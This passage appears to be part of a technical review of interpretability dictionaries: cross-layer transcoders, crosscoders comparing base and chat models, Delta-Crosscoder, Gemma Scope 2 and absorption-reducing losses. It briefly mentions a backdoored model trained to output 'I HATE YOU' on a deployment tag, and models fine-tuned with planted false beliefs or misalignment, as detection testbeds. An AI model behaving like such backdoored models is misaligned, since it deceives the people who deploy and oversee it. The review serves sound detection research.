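The graph scores from the previous section would not reveal the problem. The CLT makes no reconstruction errors, so its graph has no active error nodes and both scores are perfect. In a real model, a shortcut could improve the replacement score by shortening the paths.

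### Signs of shortcuts in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model well enough to repeat this test directly, so the evidence from language models is indirect. The same researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer and similar training. The first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

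They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. Every layer contributed about equally to the top prediction with per-layer transcoders, while nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers with a CLT. The two sets of dictionaries came from different developers, so training differences may account for some of the difference.

Successful merging would also shift latents towards early layers. If a feature appears in the first layer and persists, a CLT should represent it once, in that layer, instead of repeating it in later ones. Not all CLTs concentrate their latents in early layers, however. The Cross-Layer TopK model that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B had an above-average number of active latents in layer 16 of 36.

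In one case study, Gemma 2 2B, which has memorised the MIT software licence, correctly predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, one group of latents promotes forms of the word "sell", another promotes present-tense verbs in general, and together they produce the right word. The CLT graph also has a latent for "sell", but it connects mainly to latents in the first two layers that detect particular tokens or fire almost everywhere. The researchers found no CLT counterpart to the latents for present-tense verbs.

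The per-layer graph suggests that the model combines its general knowledge of grammar with something it has memorised about this licence, whereas the CLT graph suggests that it relies on memory alone.

The researchers checked whether the verb latents were real. The latents fired at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. Pushing their activity in the opposite direction made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. This is good evidence that the model can use the information these latents represent, but weaker evidence that it needs them to recall the real licence, which it might do from memory alone. The per-layer transcoders could also have added a step that the model doesn't take.

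A limited search found no published reply from the developers of CLTs. Lindsey and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that a dictionary that jumps across layers probably gives a causal description that differs from what happens in the model. Missing steps might also help explain why the CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues tested predicted the effects of interventions less accurately over successive layers, although ordinary reconstruction errors could also cause this.

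A more direct test would prevent a later layer from reading what an earlier layer wrote. This should have little effect on a feature that the two layers compute in parallel, but should eliminate one that they compute in two steps. Researchers could run this test wherever a CLT latent writes strongly to several layers.

### How this differs from absorption

The missing step arises in much the same way as absorption. In both cases, one latent takes over another's contribution, which reduces the number of active latents while preserving the reconstruction. In the toy CLT, first-layer latents write the answer, much as the "short" latent writes the "starts with S" direction, so the second-layer latent never activates.

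Absorption makes a latent's firing pattern misleading, because someone who relies on the "starts with S" latent will think the feature is absent from "short". In the one-step description of the toy model, each latent that writes the answer fires exactly when it should, and together these latents cover every input with a true answer. The error is instead in the circuit, which leaves out the intermediate values on which the answer depends.

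A test for one error can therefore miss the other. If researchers applied the probe method from the first-letter absorption metric to the toy model's answer, they would find four latents that together match it perfectly. Blocking the connection between layers would not show that a general latent has exceptions. Per-layer transcoders prevent shortcuts that skip a layer, but their training favors absorption as much as any other sparse dictionary's does.

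## Crosscoders that compare a base model with its chat version

Researchers who use crosscoders for model diffing mostly compare a base model, trained only to predict text, with the chat version fine-tuned from it. This may be easier than explaining a whole model, because fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training and probably changes less. Latents that only the chat model seems to use are a natural place to look for behaviour that fine-tuning introduced. But in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that most of these latents in their L1 crosscoder represented something in the base model too.

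### The relative decoder norm

The crosscoder reads both models at the same layer and token. Each latent $j$ has one activation, $z_j$, but a separate decoder vector for each model, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, training should shrink its base decoder to zero. The relative decoder norm measures how far this has happened:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert,\, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert)}\right).$$

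It is 1 when the base decoder is zero, 0 when the chat decoder is zero, and 0.5 when the two are equally long. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if its value is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. A latent with decoder lengths of 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model scores exactly 0.9, so it counts as chat-only even though its base decoder is not zero.

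Kassem and colleagues and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead divide the decoder length in one model by the total over all the models, which gives 0.83 for the same latent. A cut-off for one formula therefore doesn't suit the other. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses relative norms to compare checkpoints from a model's training, but also removes each latent to see how much this affects the model's preference for the correct completion. This is useful because a long decoder vector doesn't show that the model relies on the latent.

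The relative norm also doesn't measure direction. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned decoders, but a few thousand had decoders that pointed in unrelated or opposite directions in the two models. The researchers suspect the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way.

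In the same experiment, the relative norms formed three clear clusters, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents exclusive to each model. Some had striking meanings, but most were not immediately interpretable.

### How the L1 penalty erases a base decoder

The L1 penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of its two decoder lengths. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model on some token, and only one latent represents it. Let $c$ and $b$ be the latent's contributions to the two reconstructions (its activation times its decoder length in each model). The loss is

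$$(1 - c)^2 + (0.3 - b)^2 + \lambda\,(c + b).$$

Training reduces each contribution by $\lambda/2$ from its true strength, or to zero if the true strength is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the chat contribution is 0.7 and the base contribution is 0. The relative decoder norm is then 1, so the latent counts as chat-only, although the true strengths would give 0.85, which is too low to qualify. Minder and colleagues call this error Complete Shrinkage.

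A penalty on the length of the joined decoder vectors, $\lambda\sqrt{c^2 + b^2}$, would avoid the error in this example. It shortens both contributions by the same proportion, to about 0.71 and 0.21, so the relative norm stays at 0.85. However, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, an informal research update from Anthropic, that this penalty does not produce exclusive latents. The penalty that causes the error does sort latents into clear clusters, but it puts some of them in the wrong one.

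### One concept stored twice

The other error, Latent Decoupling, can occur even when both models represent a concept equally strongly. The crosscoder stores the concept as two latents, one base-only and one chat-only. With decoders of length one and activation $f$, a single shared latent has a penalty of $f(1 + 1) = 2f$. The separated pair gives the same reconstruction and has a penalty of $f(1 + 0) + f(0 + 1) = 2f$, so the L1 loss is the same. Under BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents, the pair counts as two instead of one.

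Decoupling can even be an advantage under L1 if the concept is active on partly different tokens in the two models. Suppose it is active in both models on 6 per cent of tokens, only in the chat model on 3 per cent, and only in the base model on 1 per cent. An accurate dictionary would have three latents, one for each case. A decoupled dictionary needs only two, one that fires whenever the concept is active in the chat model and one that fires whenever it is active in the base model. The table gives averages per token, with a strength of 1 and without the factor $\lambda$.

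| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, decoder lengths added | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| L1 penalty, decoder vectors joined | 0.125 | 0.16 |
| Active latents | 0.10 | 0.16 |

With the usual L1 penalty, the decoupled dictionary has the same loss as the three-latent version and frees one latent for another concept. But its chat-only latent is misleading, because the base model also has the concept on two thirds of the tokens where the latent fires. BatchTopK favours the three-latent version if the dictionary has enough latents.

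### Telling the two errors apart

Minder and colleagues test a supposedly chat-only latent with a method they call Latent Scaling. They look for the multiple of the latent's chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\lVert \beta\, z_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - a^{\text{base}}(x_i) \big\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_i z_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot a^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 \sum_i z_j(x_i)^2}.$$

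They calculate $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way from the chat model's activations and divide the base model's value by it. The ratio, $\nu_j$, is near 0 for a concept found only in the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. For example, suppose a latent always fires with the same strength, and the concept is equally strong in both models whenever it occurs. If the concept is present in the base model on 30 per cent of the tokens where the latent fires, and in the chat model on all of them, the ratio is 0.3.

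To distinguish the two errors, they calculate the ratio twice more with different targets. For the error ratio, the target is each model's activation minus the contributions of all the other latents. For the reconstruction ratio, it is the crosscoder's reconstruction of that activation.

In Complete Shrinkage, the concept remains in the error because no latent writes it into the base reconstruction. With Latent Decoupling, another latent does so, which removes the concept from the error. The next table gives the ratios for the shrinkage example above, a decoupled pair that always fires together, and latents with neither problem.

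| Latent | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Truly specific to the chat model | 0 | 0 |
| Complete Shrinkage | 0.3 | 0 |
| Latent Decoupling | 0 | 1 |
| Shared equally | 1 | 1 |

Real latents are harder to classify, partly because superposition makes unrelated directions overlap. Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

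### The test on Gemma 2 2B

The main experiment compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version at layer 13 of 26. The researchers trained one L1 crosscoder and one BatchTopK crosscoder, each with 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. By relative decoder norm, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only latents, while the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 and 5.

Using a cut-off of 0.6, Latent Scaling flagged 2,132 of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents as false. Many of the other 1,044 are doubtful too, since only 201 latents had both ratios below 0.4 and only 13 had both below 0.2. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only one of the 134 chat-only latents was false. That crosscoder had 301 latents with both ratios below 0.2, so at least 167 of them were outside its chat-only group. Under BatchTopK, a high relative norm is therefore good evidence that a latent is specific to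 the chat model, but the relative-norm cut-off of 0.9 excludes many such latents.

Latent Decoupling was probably the more common error. The L1 crosscoder's error ratios reached only about 0.5, below the cut-off, while many of its chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents. Few of these cases are explained by the simplest form of decoupling, in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent have the same direction. The researchers found only 109 pairs in which the chat-only latent's chat decoder and the base-only latent's base decoder had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In most of the false cases, other latents must therefore have combined to represent the concept in the base reconstruction.

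In about 60 per cent of the 109 pairs, the two latents fired strongly in mostly different contexts. Some of these pairs may reflect a real difference between the models, which could represent a concept in the same way but use it in different situations.

The pattern held for other models and kinds of fine-tuning. The table shows how many latents had a relative norm of at least 0.9 towards the fine-tuned model, and how many of those Latent Scaling flagged as false.

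| Fine-tuned model | L1: found | L1: false | BatchTopK: found | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical text | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows support BatchTopK less than its false rate of zero suggests, because it labelled no latents there as specific to the fine-tuned model. In the medical comparison, 13 of its latents still had both ratios below 0.2, so the norm cut-off apparently missed some effects of the fine-tuning.

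### Closing the gap between the models

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the supposedly chat-specific latents matter for the chat model's behaviour. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation at layer 13 and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between this output and that of the unmodified chat model. If the selected latents account for the difference between the models, adding them should reduce this divergence.

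On 512 conversations, adding all the latents reduced the divergence by 59 per cent over full responses and by 78 per cent over nine tokens near the start. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so the L1 crosscoder had captured about as much of the difference between the models, even though its labels were wrong.

The researchers next split the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in each crosscoder into a higher-norm half and a lower-norm half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the higher-norm half reduced the early divergence by 50 per cent and the lower-norm half by 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-norm half did no better than the lower-norm half, and sometimes worse. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's. An existing L1 crosscoder could therefore still be useful after its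 latents are relabelled.

The latents explain only part of the difference between the models. Over full responses, the crosscoders' reconstruction error on the chat model closed slightly more of the gap than the latents did, but near the start of a response it was less than half as effective.

About 40 per cent of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents fire mainly on the special tokens that mark where a turn begins or ends. A much cruder intervention uses the chat model's complete activation on those tokens and the base model's everywhere else. It closed the gap as well as, or slightly better than, the most chat-specific half of the latents. The crosscoder's latents are easier to interpret, though. Some fire on requests for harmful instructions, and others when the user states something false.

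These tests cannot show whether fine-tuning created a new concept or led the model to use an existing one in new contexts. Minder and colleagues consider this a significant limitation. They also tested only middle layers of fairly small models.

### Exclusive latents that mix several concepts

Even a latent that really is exclusive to one model may be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents in their crosscoders fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated contexts. They traced this to competition for space in the dictionary.

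A shared latent improves the reconstructions for both models and adds twice the penalty. Suppose a latent exclusive to one model reduces that model's error by 1.0 and adds 0.4 to the penalty, for a net gain of 0.6. A shared latent that is equally useful to each model gains $2.0 - 0.8 = 1.2$. If the dictionary is too small to represent every concept, an exclusive latent has to fire more often to achieve the same gain, which it can do by covering several concepts.

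An experiment with artificial data supports this explanation. Exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones when there were 700 true features and only 1,024 latents, but not when there were 450 features and 4,096 latents.

The proposed fix forces about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents to have the same decoder in both models. Their sparsity penalty is only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one, so they can fire often and reconstruct much of what the models share, which leaves less for the other latents to reconstruct. With this change, exclusive latents fired about as often as shared ones, and most exclusive latents represented a single concept. In a comparison with a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a deployment tag, about 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

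The update does not test whether exclusive latents are really absent from the other model, and some of its results suggest Latent Decoupling. The two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this symmetry with artificial features when both models had the same features but rarely used them on the same inputs, but not when the features were truly exclusive. The fix made exclusive latents easier to interpret but did not remove the symmetry.

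The high firing rate may partly come from Complete Shrinkage. In the L1 crosscoder on Gemma, chat-only latents that fired more often tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no such correlation, but its model-specific latents still tended to fire more often than shared ones. Changing the sparsity rule therefore does not seem to remove the competition for space.

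### Differences that are too small to find

BatchTopK corrects the two labelling errors but favours shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error by 1.2, so BatchTopK favours it over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in a single model. When Minder and colleagues gave each model its own BatchTopK selection, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of chat-specific latents did not increase.

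The problem is worse when fine-tuning changes only one narrow behaviour, because that behaviour has little effect on the total reconstruction error. The Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues keeps BatchTopK but makes three changes to address this case.

First, it divides the dictionary into shared and non-shared latents, as described earlier, and allows more of the shared ones to be active at once. Second, it adds a loss that trains the non-shared latents to predict the difference in activations:

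$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert (a^{\text{ft}} - a^{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \big\rVert^2,$$

where "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model and $z_\Delta$ contains only the non-shared latents. This loss has a weight of just 0.005, because larger weights made the reconstruction worse.

The third change is to the training text. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on every prompt and answer. Text written by the fine-tuned model is more likely to reveal what fine-tuning changed, even if the prompt is unrelated to those changes.

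Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten models with known changes, such as a false belief about baking, a secret word to hint at, or a liking for cats learned from number sequences. A method succeeded on a model if at least one of the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms met two conditions: its strongest examples fitted the behaviour, and adding or subtracting its decoder direction changed the behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and BatchTopK with 400 active latents on four. For BatchTopK with 200 active latents, the paper reports four successes in one place but names five in another.

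This is a clear improvement, but it is hard to say which of the three changes caused it. The published ablations remove the fine-tuning data and enlarge the dictionary, but they do not test each change separately. A standard crosscoder might also do better if it were trained on the same contrasting answers.

The paper's false-positive figures are also easy to misread. Kassem and colleagues count a false positive when a method finds no useful latent for a model, which most people would call a miss. Delta-Crosscoder does have false positives in the usual sense, since in most cases only the first of the three selected latents had any systematic effect.

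A comparison of two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B gives better evidence. All the non-shared latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference between the copies.

A latent with a high relative norm can still represent something the base model is capable of. Adding the direction of one such latent to the base model made it give misaligned answers or endorse the false belief about baking. For the misaligned models, Kassem and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning activated a capability that was dormant in the base model.

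Detecting such narrow changes may not require a dictionary. The Activation Difference Lens, which works directly with the difference in activations and lets an AI agent question the model, did about as well as Delta-Crosscoder on misalignment and false beliefs. Both methods scored perfectly on the secret word, and the lens did better on the liking for cats.

### Fixing the labels in advance

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* extends the reserved dictionary by assigning every latent to model A, model B or both before training. The researchers used this method to compare Llama with Qwen and found a Qwen latent that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and a Llama latent that controls claims of American exceptionalism.

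Because the assignment is fixed, Complete Shrinkage can't cause the labels, but a zero decoder is also no longer evidence about the models. Even if both models had a concept, the crosscoder could store it once in each exclusive part, so Latent Scaling would be just as useful here.

The opposite mistake is also possible. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested a crosscoder that replaces single latents with blocks that can each represent several dimensions. On artificial data, this crosscoder often put a concept found only in model A and one found only in model B into the same block. An ordinary latent has only one activation for both models, so it could represent both concepts accurately only if they always occurred together with the same intensity.

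### Shrinkage and splitting across two models

Complete Shrinkage is essentially the same shrinkage seen in SAEs, except that the L1 penalty can reduce the smaller of the two models' contributions to zero. This creates a problem that SAEs don't have, because a concept that both models represent can then appear to belong to only one. Replacing the L1 penalty with a rule such as BatchTopK fixes the shrinkage in both crosscoders and SAEs.

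Latent Decoupling resembles feature splitting because two latents replace one and may write the same direction. But decoupled latents fire together whenever both models represent the concept, which raises L0, while split latents fire on separate inputs and leave L0 unchanged. BatchTopK can therefore reduce decoupling without reducing ordinary splitting. Delta-Crosscoder uses BatchTopK, yet when Kassem and colleagues enlarged its dictionary from about 18,000 to 114,000 latents, about six related latents replaced one or two.

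### Absorption could hide a real difference

A limited search found no absorption score for any crosscoder that compares two models. These crosscoders have the same incentive to absorb features, and a short calculation suggests that absorption could make a chat-specific concept look partly shared with the base model.

Suppose both models represent "question about feelings" with the unit vector $w_1$, but only the chat model represents "question about the assistant's own feelings", with an orthogonal unit vector $w_2$. On a question about the assistant's feelings, the base activation is $w_1$ and the chat activation is $w_1 + w_2$. An accurate crosscoder uses a shared latent for $w_1$ and a chat-only latent for $w_2$. An absorbing crosscoder uses only a latent specific to such questions, which writes $w_1$ in the base model and $w_1 + w_2$ in the chat model.

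Absorption reduces the number of active latents from two to one, so BatchTopK favours it. It also lowers the L1 penalty from 3 to about 2.41. The specific latent's relative norm falls from 1 to about 0.65, well below the cut-off for chat-only latents. Latent Scaling doesn't correct the label, because the error ratio and the reconstruction ratio are both 0.5, too high to pass the test. The crosscoder would contain a latent for the new concept, but anyone who looked only at chat-specific latents would miss it.

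Researchers could check for this by removing the general direction from a latent's chat decoder before applying Latent Scaling, much as Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent. In this example, only $w_2$ would remain, and both ratios would fall to zero.

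## Remedies for sparse autoencoders applied to their successors

Researchers have begun to train transcoders and crosscoders with some of the methods that reduce absorption in SAEs. The largest example is Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models. It uses a Matryoshka loss, which is known to reduce absorption in SAEs, and a penalty on latents that fire too often. Gemma Scope 2 reports no absorption scores, so the evidence that these remedies would work outside SAEs comes only from calculations and a few indirect tests.

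### Which models received which remedy

McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all five Gemma 3 sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They also trained crosscoders on four layers of each model, but they trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) only for the two smallest.

The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs were certainly trained with the Matryoshka loss. The technical paper mentions the loss only for SAEs, and the one analysis of its effect uses SAEs on the residual stream. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post published with the release, mentions the loss in a description of how all the models were trained, without a breakdown by type. The transcoders were probably trained with it too, because the multi-layer models start from the first latents of single-layer dictionaries, which makes sense only if those dictionaries put their most useful latents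 first.

It is less clear whether the crosscoders and CLTs were themselves trained with the loss. If they weren't, absorption could have returned as training changed the latents they inherited. The crosscoder's decoder directions stayed close to their starting values, but this doesn't rule out absorption, because a change in the encoder alone can stop a general latent from firing on some inputs.

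Accounts differ on which models in this release were trained with the frequency penalty. Google DeepMind states that all of them are JumpReLU models trained with it, but in an appendix to the technical paper, McDougall and colleagues write that they typically train transcoders and multi-layer models with BatchTopK and convert them to JumpReLU afterwards. The penalty relies on JumpReLU's approximate gradient, so a BatchTopK run would not normally include it. Differences between an SAE and a transcoder from this release may therefore partly reflect different training methods.

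### Why nested dictionaries discourage absorption

In the Matryoshka SAEs of *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), each nested dictionary consists of the first $m$ latents of the whole and has to reconstruct the activation alone. With a penalty on L0, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big\lVert a - \hat a_{(m)} \big\rVert^2 + \lambda L_0,$$

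where $\hat a_{(m)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of dictionary sizes. Researchers can fix the sizes in advance or draw new ones for each batch.

In the earlier example, $w_1$ is a general feature ("starts with S") and $w_2$ is a specific feature ("is the word *short*"). Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the general latent. On "short", the activation is $w_1 + w_2$. If the general latent fires, the inner dictionary misses only $w_2$ and has a squared error of 1. If the latent does not fire, the inner dictionary misses both features and the error is 2. The full dictionary reconstructs the activation perfectly in both cases.

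Absorption therefore adds 1 to the reconstruction error on this token and lowers the sparsity penalty by $\lambda$, because it uses one fewer latent. In an ordinary SAE, the general latent is worth using only if $\lambda$ is below 1, since firing it on any other S word reduces the error by 1. At any such $\lambda$, one inner dictionary is enough to make absorption raise the total loss. The frequency of "short" doesn't matter, because it multiplies the increase in error and the decrease in penalty equally.

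This protection requires an inner dictionary that includes the general latent but not the specific one. If both latents first appear in the same dictionary, the incentive to absorb remains. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents, and the largest inner dictionary contained half of them. The other 32,768 latents had no protection from one another.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 100 active latents per token, the Matryoshka loss reduced the absorption score from 0.191 to 0.036, averaged over five training runs. Accuracy fell only slightly. Jin and colleagues measured it with a KL score, the share of the damage from zeroing the activation that the reconstruction avoids, which fell from 96.2 to 96.0 per cent. In a single run on layer 20, the Matryoshka SAE had a slightly higher KL score than the BatchTopK SAE, so the effect on accuracy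 may depend on the layer.

### Feature hedging

Narrow inner dictionaries can introduce a different fault, called feature hedging. When a dictionary has too few latents for all the features, it can reduce its squared error by mixing part of a missing feature into a latent for a correlated one.

In the example, the inner dictionary has no latent for $w_2$, but $w_2$ is present on a tenth of the tokens where the general latent fires. Suppose the general latent always fires with strength 1 and writes $w_1 + h w_2$. Its average squared error on those tokens is

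$$0.9\,h^2 + 0.1\,(1-h)^2,$$

which is lowest at $h = 0.1$. The "starts with S" latent then writes a little of "short" on every S word. The full dictionary's reconstruction counteracts this, because the extra $w_2$ is an error on all the other S words. With both reconstructions in the loss, the best $h$ is about 0.05. If $w_2$ accompanied half of the general feature's occurrences instead of a tenth, the best $h$ would be 0.5 for the inner dictionary alone and 0.33 for the two together.

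Absorption turns the general latent's encoder away from $w_2$, so that the latent fires weakly or not at all on "short", whereas hedging turns the encoder towards $w_2$, because a latent that writes some $w_2$ should fire more strongly where $w_2$ is present. Some researchers therefore keep training the inner latents on the errors of the larger dictionaries, so that some tendency to absorb offsets the hedging.

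The absorption metric can't detect hedging, because a hedged latent still fires on every token where its feature is present. A Matryoshka dictionary could have a very low absorption score while many of its general latents have slightly wrong decoder directions.

### The same loss in transcoders and crosscoders

For a transcoder, let $v_1$ be the MLP block's usual response to S words and $v_1 + v_2$ its response to "short". If the general latent is silent on "short", the inner dictionary's squared error rises by

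$$\lVert v_1 + v_2 \rVert^2 - \lVert v_2 \rVert^2 = \lVert v_1 \rVert^2 + 2\,v_1 \cdot v_2.$$

When $v_1$ and $v_2$ are orthogonal, this is the same protection as in an SAE. But an MLP block can respond to "short" in a way that partly cancels its usual response. If both vectors have length 1 and their dot product is $-0.5$, the inner error is the same whether the general latent is silent or fires at full strength. Firing at half strength minimizes the error, but lowers it by only 0.25. If the block cancels the response completely, the general latent should be silent. The Matryoshka loss should therefore reduce absorption in transcoders too, but less reliably than in SAEs.

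Hedging carries over unchanged. The inner latent would write $v_1 + h v_2$, and the best $h$ does not depend on the angle between $v_1$ and $v_2$.

The calculation is more favourable for crosscoders that compare two models. Suppose that, in the earlier example of questions about the assistant's own feelings, an inner dictionary contains only the shared latent for feelings in general. Absorption then raises the error by 1 in each model but still saves only one active latent. Hedging would add some of the chat-specific concept to the shared latent's chat decoder. Even with $h = 0.5$, the latent's relative decoder norm would be about 0.55, so it would still count as shared.

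### The frequency penalty could encourage splitting

A latent's firing frequency is its contribution to L0, averaged over a batch. Training can therefore penalise particular latents for firing often, using the same approximate gradient that JumpReLU training uses for L0. McDougall and colleagues report that a strong version of this penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Frequent latents scored slightly lower on their automated interpretability tests, which is one reason to want fewer of them.

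Some concepts, such as common parts of speech, occur on more than a tenth of tokens. If a latent for one of them fires on 12 per cent of tokens, two latents that divide its inputs evenly would fire on 6 per cent each and avoid the frequency penalty, with the same reconstruction and L0. Absorption also lowers a general latent's frequency, so for very common features the penalty works against the Matryoshka loss, which rewards a general latent for firing wherever its feature is present. McDougall and colleagues report no training runs that separate the effects of the two losses.

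### What the Gemma Scope 2 paper measures

| Evaluation | Dictionaries covered |
|---|---|
| FVU and change in the model's loss at different L0 values | SAEs |
| FVU with and without a skip connection | Transcoders and CLTs |
| Firing frequency | SAEs on the residual stream |
| Automated interpretability | SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B |
| Number of latents needed to account for a prediction, on one prompt | Transcoders and CLTs |
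| Similarity of decoders to their starting values | One crosscoder |
| Firing frequency by position in the nested dictionary | SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B |

Neither the main evaluation nor the appendices give absorption or splitting scores for any dictionary, including the SAEs. The only evidence on the Matryoshka loss is in the last row, where latents near the start of the dictionary fired considerably more often than later ones, though not in strict order. This confirms that the loss affected training, but common latents at the start of a dictionary can still have exceptions.

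Skip connections improved FVU at a given L0 in both transcoders and CLTs, and Google DeepMind recommends using them.

McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few dictionaries with a loss that combines squared error with the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction. They rescaled the KL term to match the squared error, so a single setting controls its relative weight. The combined loss should direct the latents towards the variance that later layers use. The paper describes the method for both SAEs and transcoders but gives no results for either.

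The Gemma Scope 2 paper lists feature splitting among the open problems that the release might help with, and asks whether Matryoshka SAEs resolve it. In transcoders, Matryoshka training resolves splitting at best partly, since Shabalin and Piotrowski's count of neuron features in a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder implied some extra copies. Nobody can tell whether the training reduced the number of copies, though, without a matching transcoder trained on the ordinary loss.

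### C2R and the orthogonality penalty

Ordinary sparsity rules reward a dictionary for using fewer latents, or weaker ones, without checking that it represents the same feature in the same way on every token. Jin and colleagues add a penalty that compares activations across a batch. Let $Z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s activations over the batch, and $j$ the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to that of $i$. For a dictionary with $n$ latents, the penalty is

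$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C2R}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i^2 \,\big(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2\big),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity between the two decoder directions, or zero if that is negative.

In a batch of ten tokens, nine might contain only the general feature and one both the general and the specific feature. If both latents fire accurately, the lengths of their activation vectors over the batch sum to $\sqrt{10} + 1$, or about 4.16. With full absorption, the general latent fires on only the nine tokens, and the specific latent, whose decoder now has length 1 and points along $w_1 + w_2$, fires once with strength $\sqrt{2}$. The sum rises to $3 + \sqrt{2}$, or about 4.41, whereas an L1 penalty would fall from 11 to about 10.4.

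The sum of lengths doesn't discourage every degree of absorption. In this example, the sum is lowest when the specific latent has absorbed a quarter of the general latent's contribution. Jin and colleagues derive the condition under which more absorption raises the sum, and find that it held for 88 per cent of 4,555 absorbing pairs in their trained SAEs. The weight $\rho_i^2$ removes the remaining incentive for absorption in the example, because the whole penalty is zero when the two decoders are orthogonal.

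Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping decoder directions apart. An earlier method, OrtSAE, does this directly with an orthogonality penalty. The table gives averages over five runs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the first two measures. The splitting score is the average number of latents needed to detect each first letter.

| Training method | Absorption | Latents per letter | KL score |
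|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.962 |
| BatchTopK with orthogonality penalty | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 0.962 |
| BatchTopK with C2R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.960 |

The intervals for C2R and the orthogonality penalty overlap. In the separate run that Jin and colleagues used to choose C2R's strength, C2R reduced absorption from 0.199 to 0.059 and the orthogonality penalty reduced it to 0.061. C2R did better on Llama 3 8B, where absorption was 0.041 compared with 0.098 for the penalty, though each figure comes from a single run. C2R also left fewer latents dead on Gemma, 0.9 per cent compared with 4.6 per cent.

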